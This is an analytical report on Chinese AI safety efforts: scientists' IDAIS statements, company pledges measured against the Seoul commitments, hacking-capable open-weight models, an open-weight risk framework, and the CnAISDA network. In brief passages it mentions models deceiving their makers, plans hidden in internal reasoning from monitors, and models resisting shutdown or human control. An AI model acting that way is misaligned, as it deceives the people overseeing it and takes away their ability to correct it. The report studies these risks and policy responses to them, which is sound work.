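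The Singapore documents are better evidence that Chinese and Western researchers want to study the same questions than that they expect the same dangers, because someone can endorse a list of research priorities while thinking the worst outcomes are very unlikely. The documents also overlap with IDAIS in content. The claim that AI outperforms PhD-level experts in parts of biology appears in both the London statement and the 2026 Singapore edition, three months apart. Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Russell contributed to both, so the two appearances are not independent evidence.

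### How much the testimony is worth

In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels argues that these people deserve a hearing because they are "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside. He compares IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. His magazine, *Noema*, belongs to one of the Venice hosts.

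Yao, at least, is an expert on part of the subject. He won the Turing Award for work on the theory of computation, the branch of computer science that proves what algorithms can do. In July 2025 he told a Chinese business outlet that AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithm design (Jin 2025, *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*). He is well placed to make that point, but the lack of a proof that a system is safe is not evidence that it is dangerous, and in the same interview he attributed the worry about losing control to "several experts". He was blunter a month earlier, when he warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people" and called for attention to existential risks, according to MIRI.

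These warnings matter because a person might sign a statement at a meeting abroad and then keep quiet at home. Yao spoke up at home, and so did Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University whose name is not on any of the first four IDAIS lists. At the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Zheng warned that once AI takes charge of its own training, it could develop beyond human prediction and control. Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken in public about frontier AI safety, and that he had briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, on AI three months earlier. Because Zheng is outside the usual circle, his warning is better evidence that the concern is widely shared than another signature from inside it would be.

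Chinese scientists have probably risked little at home by calling for human control of AI. In July 2023, before the first IDAIS meeting, China's ambassador to the UN had already warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". The more awkward parts of the statements concern open models. In London, Yao and Zhang endorsed delaying some frontier releases and said delays were particularly important for open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released. China's leading developers release their models this way, so the recommendation goes against a national commercial interest, though the professors themselves would lose nothing by it.

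Many signatories also stand to gain from what they ask for. Yang Yaodong, who signed in Beijing and Venice, runs an alignment laboratory at Peking University. If developers and governments did spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, the laboratory would be an obvious candidate for funding. Yang is therefore not entirely disinterested, but this is no reason to doubt Yang's sincerity, since people often choose to work on problems they think are important.

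The way IDAIS produces its statements further weakens them as evidence. Its organisers, who come from the Western safety field, choose whom to invite. If they invited someone for already being worried, that person's signature is no new evidence of concern. It is also hard to tell who refused to sign. Tsinghua AIR reported that more than 20 people took part in the first meeting and only some signed. Zhou Bowen attended the Shanghai meeting, which his laboratory co-hosted, but is not on the list of signatories. His absence from the list may have had nothing to do with disagreement, since two of the laboratory's researchers signed and he later joined the Singapore steering committee.

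The participants also negotiate the wording. Gardels printed a version of the Venice statement in which funds for safety and verification research would eventually match a third of spending on AI research and development. The official text, which also appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), says "a significant fraction" instead. Gardels probably had an earlier draft. A signature on a compromise text shows that the signatory found it acceptable, but we cannot tell which sentences he or she would have written unprompted.

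None of the statements reports a new experiment by its signatories. The evidence for the Shanghai statement's claim about existing systems is in the case studies, and a reader who has checked those learns little more from the list of names. There is less evidence to check for claims about the coming decades, so readers have to rely more on who signed.

### Are the signatories typical?

Twenty-five people are a tiny, non-random sample of Chinese AI researchers. Singer and colleagues describe the people behind CnAISDA, who include Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, as policy entrepreneurs with a long record of warning about catastrophic risk. Their views are a poor guide to what most Chinese researchers think. Finding that out would take a survey with a known response rate.

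Statements by scientific societies give a rough idea of what larger groups of Chinese scientists will endorse. Four days before the London meeting opened, 16 societies in fields such as automation, electronics and computer science issued their own initiative on AI governance. It made points that most people who work on AI, in any country, could agree to. According to Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026), the societies called for an open, fair and inclusive system and stressed both AI's benefits and the need for security.

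Some Chinese scholars are openly sceptical of such efforts. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that AI risk is "constructed", and that countries and companies compete to define it in ways that suit them. On this account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes Silicon Valley look indispensable, China's position that AI safety is a global public good challenges Western dominance, and scientists and officials agree at conferences and then go back to competing. The essay appeared in China Daily and on the website of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which Fu Ying directed when she signed the Venice statement.

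Dong does not deny that the dangers are real, and calls solid technical research and practical safeguards essential. The essay is therefore a reason to give less weight to scientists' agreement about the risk, but not direct evidence against the risk itself. Its argument is strongest against the Venice slogan, which suited Beijing's diplomacy as well as the scientists' purposes. It is much weaker against the Shanghai claim that some models already deceive their makers, because laboratories can test that claim.

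## Safety pledges by Chinese companies and what followed

Few people from Chinese AI companies signed the scientists' statements, but several of the companies have made their own safety pledges. Pledges are better evidence than opinions in one respect, because outsiders can compare them with what the companies do next.

### What the Seoul commitments require

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually called the Seoul commitments. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the 16. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety".

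The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Under the main commitments, each company assesses its models for severe risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explains how it chose them, and says how it will keep risks below them. If it can't keep risks below them, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

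Each signatory agreed to publish these plans as a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that promises to avoid "unacceptable" risk without defining the word has therefore not met the commitments. But they are voluntary, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

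Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. Only Zhipu signed in Seoul. Singer warns against reading this as a lack of interest, noting that China often launches a domestic version of an international project before joining the original.

Two more Chinese companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page records that new organisations joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Magic, a Californian start-up. The two Chinese companies signed up three days before the Paris summit, when their frameworks were due.

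### The Chinese version

By then China had its own pledge. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies signed the safety commitments of the AI Industry Alliance, which CAICT manages. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Some of the wording is identical to the Seoul text, which Singer thinks directly inspired the drafters. The table compares the two texts, using descriptions of the Chinese one from Singer and from Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19*.

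| Subject | Seoul commitments | Industry Alliance commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess severe risks throughout a model's life, including before release | Identify and reduce risks throughout development |
| Testing | Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses) by insiders and outsiders | Red-teaming and other safety and security tests |
| Thresholds | Define intolerable risk and monitor how close a model comes to it | No such pledge |
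| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the thresholds | No such pledge |
| Transparency | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Increase transparency and allow outside oversight |
| Staff | Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources | Fund dedicated safety teams |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | Protect data, software and hardware |
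| Open-source models | No specific clause | Adopt suitable safety measures |
| Research | Study risks to society and improve risk assessment | Study frontier safety, especially for agents and robots |

The Chinese companies promised to look for risks and reduce them, but not to hold back a model whose risks they could not reduce. The omission was probably deliberate, since anyone who borrowed phrases from the Seoul text would also have seen its clauses on thresholds. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI, a few years after a crackdown on the technology industry.

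According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up by asking the signatories to describe their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods of evaluating risk, and cited OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks.

In July 2025 CAICT published ratings of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, which had all signed the pledge. Ding reports that CAICT rated two models high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable". Because the pledge contains no threshold, a high-risk rating did not oblige the companies to take any specific action.

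That same month, the commitments reappeared at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, this time under CnAISDA. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the new version as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek did not sign it. The company may have disagreed with something in the text or just not bothered to sign. Its absence suggests that signing was not compulsory, which makes the other signatures slightly better evidence than compulsory ones would be.

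### The missed deadline

In October 2025, eight months after the frameworks were due, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments. It called compliance elsewhere "patchy".

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 companies had published frameworks. Twenty companies had signed the commitments, so at least eight signatories had not published one, and at least five of those were from outside China.

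Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, also graded the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have received 54% overall.

Some of the weakest parts were those emphasized most in Seoul. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and thresholds often relied on unmeasurable words like "severe". Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major decisions like pausing development. Some had weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. Plans for dealing with loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and usually just listed open research questions.

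These scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Nuclear industry standards are also demanding for a field this young. Still, unlike the Chinese signatories, even Cohere had published something that outsiders could criticise and later hold it to.

A Western framework, though, doesn't prove sincere concern, since a company could publish one only to satisfy regulators. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. Companies that follow the EU's Code of Practice have to give theirs to European regulators.

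### Two models with a talent for hacking

Chinese companies' conduct became more interesting in 2026, when their open-weight models got good at hacking. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known vulnerabilities. Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. In the meantime, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments.

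Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly giving safety as a reason for delaying an open release, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Concordia later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so Wagner is not entirely independent of the company.

The delay gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers could use the same model to look for them. Z.ai's models had already found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the core of the Linux operating system. But Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which permanently require organisations to register before using their most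 capable hacking models.

Z.ai also had not finished testing when it announced how long the delay would last. It presumably expected the tests to go well, or did not expect the results to change its plans much. Under the Seoul commitments, the release should depend on the test results, however long testing takes.

There are decent arguments for releasing such a model anyway. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach that involved OpenAI's models because the leading American models' safeguards stopped them from helping, according to Axios. Still, The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that an outside evaluation found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the best American models in capability but far behind in safety.

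Moonshot, a Beijing start-up that never signed the Seoul commitments, changed its approach between July and October. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, two government bodies, Britain's UK AISI and America's CAISI, tested the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rates it significantly below the latest frontier models at hacking. The testers also found that its safeguards failed to block offensive use, according to the trade news site Forkast (2026). Moonshot went ahead with the open release.

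Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data and simulated practice environments for its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). K3.1 Pro was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

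Moonshot's measures are more impressive than a two-week delay, because the company accepted a permanently weaker model and users cannot easily restore the missing skills. However, its stated aim is to avoid extending the frontier, which depends on what competitors release. If a competitor releases a more capable hacking model, Moonshot can release one just as capable and still meet that aim. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same problem in several Western frameworks and warned that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry.

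ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly set up an AI data and safety department in August, at the same level as its main product divisions. The department grew out of a data team, and TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) lists its tasks as finding, generating and cleaning training data, setting standards and checking quality. Its known work is less about safety than its name suggests, since a company would need people to do all of these tasks even if it had no interest in safety.

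### The open-weight framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published guidance on managing the risks of releasing a model's weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, start from a practical problem. Most safety frameworks assume that the developer can watch how people use a model, block abusive users and withdraw it if something goes wrong. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this after release. The guidance therefore adapts each of six stages of risk management:

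1. Risk identification. The developer looks for dangers that openness makes worse. People can strip out a model's safeguards, for example, or damage them by accident through fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new examples.
2. Risk thresholds. The developer uses red and yellow lines from an earlier framework by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia. It sets its safety margin by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm.
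3. Risk analysis. The developer tampers with its own model before release to find out the worst that others could do with it. It also compares the model with what is already available.
4. Risk evaluation. The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can release a green model fully and a yellow one in stages or to approved users. It suspends or postpones the release of a red one.
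5. Risk mitigation. The developer does as much as possible before release. Tse and colleagues particularly favour filtering dangerous material out of the training data, because nobody can reactivate a skill that the model never learned.
6. Risk governance. The developer sets up committees and audits, and the companies that adapt or host the model do the same. Who is responsible when somebody modifies a model to do harm remains an open question.

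The fifth stage describes roughly what Moonshot had done with Kimi K3.1 Pro. It fits Z.ai's own conduct less well, since Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to be better at hacking. Tse and colleagues also explain that filtering is not enough by itself, because a user can put the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool. But they think filtering works better than trying to make a trained model forget. Researchers have undone some of the best methods for making models forget by fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples.

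The threshold for publishing a model's weights ought to be based on the least prepared society, but the guidance doesn't include this. Tse and colleagues say that a model might be acceptable in a society with good defences and unacceptable in one without them. But nobody can publish weights for one society only, so a model whose risks a rich country with strong cybersecurity could manage will also reach attackers who target hospitals in poor countries.

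Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of the first stage because they found no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes this risk worse than releasing the model as a closed product does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears.

This position concerns only the extra risk from openness, not the danger of loss of control itself. Openness would probably still make some difference, because if an open model turned out to resist human control, its developer could neither recall it nor make everyone install a corrected version.

 

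The omission is also only partial, because the red lines in the second stage cover loss of control. A developer who followed the guidance would suspend the release of a model that crossed one. Tse and colleagues also want developers to disclose whether anyone monitors a model's internal reasoning, since a model could form a harmful plan there while its visible answers looked safe. In practice, Chinese companies have acted mainly on misuse. Z.ai's delay and Moonshot's filter both dealt with hacking, a danger they could measure in their own tests.

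### Does it meet the Seoul terms?

As written, the guidance covers much of what the Seoul commitments require, including thresholds, a procedure for testing models against them and a rule for suspending a release. Tse and colleagues recommend weighing their four considerations together instead of testing each one, so an outsider would find the overall judgement hard to check, though many Western frameworks are no more precise.

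The bigger problem is that the guidance only makes recommendations to developers in general, while under the Seoul commitments each company is supposed to state what it will do itself. Three of the guidance's eight contributors work at Z.ai, but the company does not promise in it to apply the six stages to its next model. The guidance does not identify who at Z.ai could stop a release. It presents the release of GLM-5.3 as a good example but does not specify which zone the model belonged in. It also covers only open-weight models, and it came out 21 months after the Seoul deadline.

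Z.ai's framework therefore does not meet the Seoul terms. Z.ai could fix most of this with a short statement that commits it to following the guidance, names the people responsible, and specifies the test results that would make it hold a model back. Until then, its framework is less binding than Anthropic's 34% framework.

### Other reasons to look careful

Apart from concern about the risks, a company's most obvious reason to do any of these things is to please regulators. Singer notes that the Industry Alliance's recommendations and pledge of 2019 and 2020 formed the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that knew this had good reason to sign the alliance's next pledge.

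By the summer of 2026 the pressure was more direct. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options up to a ban on public release. On 13 August, the day before Z.ai announced its delay, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) described an emerging policy under which frontier models would face a security review and the most sensitive would stay in China. A company that wants to keep releasing its weights can argue against a ban more easily if it has shown that it can manage releases itself. The guidance that Z.ai wrote with Concordia, which discusses the benefits of open weights at some length before the risks, would also help with that argument.

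Reputation abroad matters for similar reasons. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* points out that open releases have put Chinese technology into workflows around the world. Foreign businesses may be more willing to rely on a model if its developer has signed the same pledge as OpenAI and Google.

Z.ai also has shareholders to consider. Chinese media call it the world's first listed large-model company, according to China AI News Digest's *China AI News Daily* (2026). The website Observatory Agent Phenomenology puts its 2024 revenue at only about $43 million and describes its market value as a bet on extreme growth. Investors might therefore welcome the claim that its new model is so good at hacking that it must be held back for two weeks. Investor interest is a less likely explanation for Zhipu's signature in Seoul, which came almost two years before those reports.

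None of these motives explains Moonshot's filter as easily. A lower score makes a model harder to advertise, and Moonshot gave up a skill that Z.ai was promoting as a service to defenders. Regulation is the best alternative explanation. A week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools that find vulnerabilities. But Moonshot had to filter the data before it trained the model, so it probably started well before the proposal came out. It may have expected the restrictions because of the discussions in July and August, or it may have worried about what people would do with the model.

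## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks. Its founders describe it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes abroad. It represents China in talks with those institutes and holds meetings, but it does not test models. Chinese companies reissued their safety pledge under its name in July 2025, when it was five months old.

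### Rival bids

Singer and colleagues, whose history of CnAISDA draws on dozens of interviews, trace the wish for a Chinese institute to late 2023, when Britain and the United States announced theirs. The first public hint came in June 2024 at BAAI's conference in Beijing. Several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea in reply to Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit. In July the Third Plenum called for a system to supervise AI anquan. Its decision did not promise an institute, but rumours of one spread over the following months.

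Several groups wanted to serve as China's AI safety institute. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, launched in September 2024, two months after a group with a similar name in Shanghai. Beijing-AISI is roughly a city-level version of a national safety institute, but it seems to have had larger ambitions. Liu Chao Lab at Beijing Normal University published a description of it as working with institutions across the country and amplifying "China's voice".

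Zeng Yi, who leads Beijing-AISI, had already announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June. In a September speech at the United Nations, he showed a slide that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. That name is a literal translation of CnAISDA's current Chinese name. DigiChina found an anonymous website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive first captured that month. Yet in late October and early November, AI policy experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its institute. Zeng may have had early knowledge of an official plan, or the eventual founders may have adopted the name he was using. Neither Beijing-AISI nor the Shanghai group became the national institute.

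The international network of safety institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, though some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting. DigiChina thinks China's lack of an institute was at least part of the reason. It can hardly have been the whole reason, because France was a founding member and did not announce its own institute until January 2025. Some observers wondered whether the organisers simply preferred like-minded countries.

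CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), led by Xue Lan, helped organise the event and published an account of it, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue told the audience that CnAISDA would represent China in dialogue with safety institutes around the world. The event's theme was progress in AI technology and its applications, and the head of an industry ministry laboratory spoke about AI in farming, business and health care. In I-AIIG's summary, the clearest warnings about losing control of AI came from two foreign guests, Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation.

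### Members and leading figures

Concordia AI sorts the founding members into three groups:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both of which belong to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology.

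The state supervises all eight, and none of them is a company. Unlike the others, CCID has little to do with AI. It mostly provides research and support to industry, including more than twenty organisations it coordinates, such as the China Semiconductor Industry Association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to do the administrative work, or to speak for economic development among many people who worry about safety.

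Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are both at the university, and so are most of its best-known people:

- **Andrew Yao** gives it scientific standing. He runs Tsinghua's College of AI and also heads the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, so he has a leading post at two of the eight members. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai he said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated".
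- **Xue Lan** connects it to the State Council, which he advises. He was also the lead drafter of a Chinese paper on AI safety as a global public good, which came out two months before the IDAIS meeting in Venice took up the same theme.
- **Fu Ying** is its main public advocate, though Singer and colleagues did not find her on its website. Her centre at Tsinghua had its own foreign contacts long before CnAISDA existed. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, count 14 dialogues on AI and security between the centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington since October 2019.

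Two prominent figures come from elsewhere. Zhou Bowen directs Shanghai AI Lab and is known for the "45-degree law", his proposal that safety should improve in proportion to capability. Zeng Yi belongs to CnAISDA through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, even though the coalition left out Beijing-AISI.

CnAISDA is an "association" only in English. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network" (网络), which describes it better. Singer and colleagues think the founders may have avoided "network" in English to prevent confusion with the international network of institutes. They also point out that "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese, perhaps to emphasize safety to foreigners and development to Chinese officials. But the English name may just be unsettled, since "development" comes first in the title of I-AIIG's English account of the launch and on another I-AIIG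 page (2026) from a year later.

### How it compares with other institutes

Britain and the United States each created a new organisation inside government, while China divided the job among existing organisations, much as Canada and France did.

| Institute | Form | Main work | Place in the international network, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute | New government body | Tests models, does research, works with foreign institutes | Founding member |
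| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New government body, renamed in June 2025 | Tests models, does research, works with foreign institutes | Founding member and first chair |
| Canadian and French institutes | Networks of existing organisations | Members share the mandate | Both countries were founding members |
| CnAISDA | Network of eight existing institutions | Represents China abroad, holds meetings, advises the government | Did not yet exist, and China was not a member |

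The network structure has some advantages. Beijing did not have to choose among institutions that all had a claim to the role, and it left open who might regulate frontier models later. CnAISDA could also draw on the technical experience of members such as CAICT, BAAI and Shanghai AI Lab, which all evaluate models, though under their own names.

The gap in resources is harder to excuse. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In October 2025, eight months after CnAISDA's launch, AI Frontiers reported that the association had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. A body meant to supervise Chinese developers would presumably have a website in their language.

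CnAISDA's formal status was also unclear at first. Fu Ying wrote in the South China Morning Post that it was "established with government support", but no official had confirmed this publicly. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, did so in July 2025. Officials have still not explained what the support consists of.

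### The record since Paris

Huo was speaking at CnAISDA's first big event after the launch, a three-hour plenary at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Concordia AI notes that no main session at the conference had focused on AI safety before. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned there that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The warning mattered because CAICT tests companies' models. According to AI Frontiers, CnAISDA's panels also covered the risks of AI agents and technical ways to verify international agreements, topics that were probably new to many in the audience.

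In March 2026 CnAISDA experts joined a meeting at Tsinghua with the Safe AI Forum, a foreign organisation whose researchers presented work on international agreements about extreme risks. I-AIIG's report names people from Tsinghua, CAICT and the Safe AI Forum, but nobody from CnAISDA. CnAISDA has no staff of its own, so the experts presumably worked for one of its members.

CnAISDA held its session at the 2026 World AI Conference behind closed doors on the evening of 18 July. The session was more technical than the launch event and covered how to evaluate frontier models, set safety standards and get countries to accept each other's results. I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) reports that more than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands.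 Yao described Tsinghua's work on automated evaluation and listed three kinds of risk: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". A researcher from Shanghai AI Lab presented a way to grade how well organisations manage AI safety.

After the meeting, CnAISDA promised to keep advancing research on safety evaluation and to promote standards. This sounds a little more ambitious than representing China abroad, but I-AIIG's account does not indicate that CnAISDA had gained staff, a budget or the power to demand access to a company's model. The account also does not mention any joint test with a foreign institute, or specify whether the British and American visitors worked for their countries' institutes.

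US policy may partly explain the lack of joint tests. The US government put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, which bars American organisations from trading with BAAI or transferring technology to it. American officials also worry that technical cooperation on safety could help China improve models with military uses. Other countries have been more open. Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and Britain's institute had approached Chinese organisations before CnAISDA existed. These contacts show that foreigners can work with a member without going through the network.

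Beijing could have provided the missing staff and money without anyone's permission, so foreign distrust does not explain their absence. Beijing has instead given some of the network's leaders authority elsewhere. In 2026 Zhou Bowen became chair of a group that works on AI safety standards, with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of the vice-chairs, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The other vice-chairs come from state cybersecurity bodies and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on 31 March, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and suggested that countries seek ways to recognise each other's evaluations.

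CnAISDA also has competition in representing China abroad on AI. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed that their governments would discuss AI directly, as Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes. Two months later China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai with 29 founding countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). Governments no longer depend on CnAISDA's professors to arrange talks with Beijing about AI, though diplomats may still need somewhere to send technical questions.

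### Concern or a seat at the table?

The best evidence that CnAISDA's founders care about extreme risks is the document they presented in Paris, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in English and Chinese. The English text calls for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for thresholds that would give early warning of systems with "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese text is slightly weaker because it calls for early warning about such systems without mentioning thresholds. But both versions refer to existential risk, so the founders did not add the phrase only for foreign readers.

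The founders included loss of control a month after France and India had left it out of their own announcements, so they were probably not just copying the newest institutes. They may have been copying Britain's institute, which had made such risks a priority in 2023, since their document describes the work of safety institutes in terms close to Britain's. A simpler explanation is that Yao, Xue and Zeng had been warning about these risks for years.

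That explanation makes the document more sincere but less informative, because all three had already signed IDAIS statements, which also call for red lines. For a reader who has already counted those signatures, the document is not a separate expert opinion. It does add some evidence about the state, which allowed them to describe AI as a possible threat to human existence while they were representing China.

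The state could allow this without sharing the worry, and much of the record fits Singer and colleagues' view that the state mainly wanted to take part in global discussions. China had just missed the first meeting of the international network. The founders launched their body at a foreign summit, gave it an English website, and introduced it as the Chinese partner for other institutes. The body imposed nothing on Chinese developers.

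An American account of talks between the two governments points to a similar motive. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, a former Biden administration official recalls that China at first gave proposals to discuss AI safety "a cold shoulder". The official says China changed its approach after realising that the world was looking to the two most powerful countries for leadership, and that it saw little downside in talking. This is one side's recollection, and it concerns meetings between leaders, not the founding of CnAISDA. The same motive could still apply to CnAISDA, because a network with no budget has even less downside than a summit.

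Fu Ying's article shows how the two motives can coexist. She raised the possibility of serious risks from future AI and urged the major AI powers to cooperate on them. She also defended open-source models, which many Chinese companies release, against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She argued that openness may make misuse easier but also helps people find problems. This argument is reasonable, and many Western researchers would accept it, but it also suits China's industry. The founding document, however, calls for the world to be able to stop the spread of dangerous models, which is very difficult once anyone can download them.

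### What a testing mandate would add

AI Frontiers argued that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that China's leaders were focusing on frontier risks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that leaders who were seriously worried about extreme risks would back a body like the present CnAISDA with probability 0.9, and that leaders who only wanted a seat in international talks would do so with probability 0.8. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so CnAISDA's existence would raise the probability that the leaders are worried from 50% to only 53%.

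Suppose that seriously worried leaders would give the association money and the power to test models with probability 0.5, since they might prefer to give the job to CAICT or a ministry. Leaders who only wanted a seat would do so with probability 0.1, because testing costs money and might embarrass a national champion. A testing mandate would then be five times as likely under worried leaders, so it would raise an even chance of serious worry to 83%. The lack of a mandate is mild evidence against serious worry and would lower an even chance to 36%. These results depend on the assumed probabilities.

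A mandate would also have practical value. In *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society argues that in the talks between Washington and Beijing, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless each side has agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on the results. CnAISDA is currently a channel. If an American institute told it about a dangerous ability in a new kind of model, it could pass on the message and ask a member to investigate, but it could not require a Chinese company to hand over its own model for the same test.

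Its members have some of the skills needed for testing, but they have other interests too. BAAI develops large models itself, and Shanghai AI Lab exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry. A testing body with its own staff could more easily publish results that the industry disliked. Britain's institute also faces some political pressure, but it has no competing model to protect.

The content of the tests would matter as much as the power to run them. Because anquan covers political content, a Chinese testing mandate might deal mostly with answers that embarrass the government. CAICT and other members already test for some of these. Such a mandate would show that Beijing wants control over what chatbots say, which is already clear. It would be evidence of concern about loss of control only if it covered behaviors like deception and resistance to shutdown.

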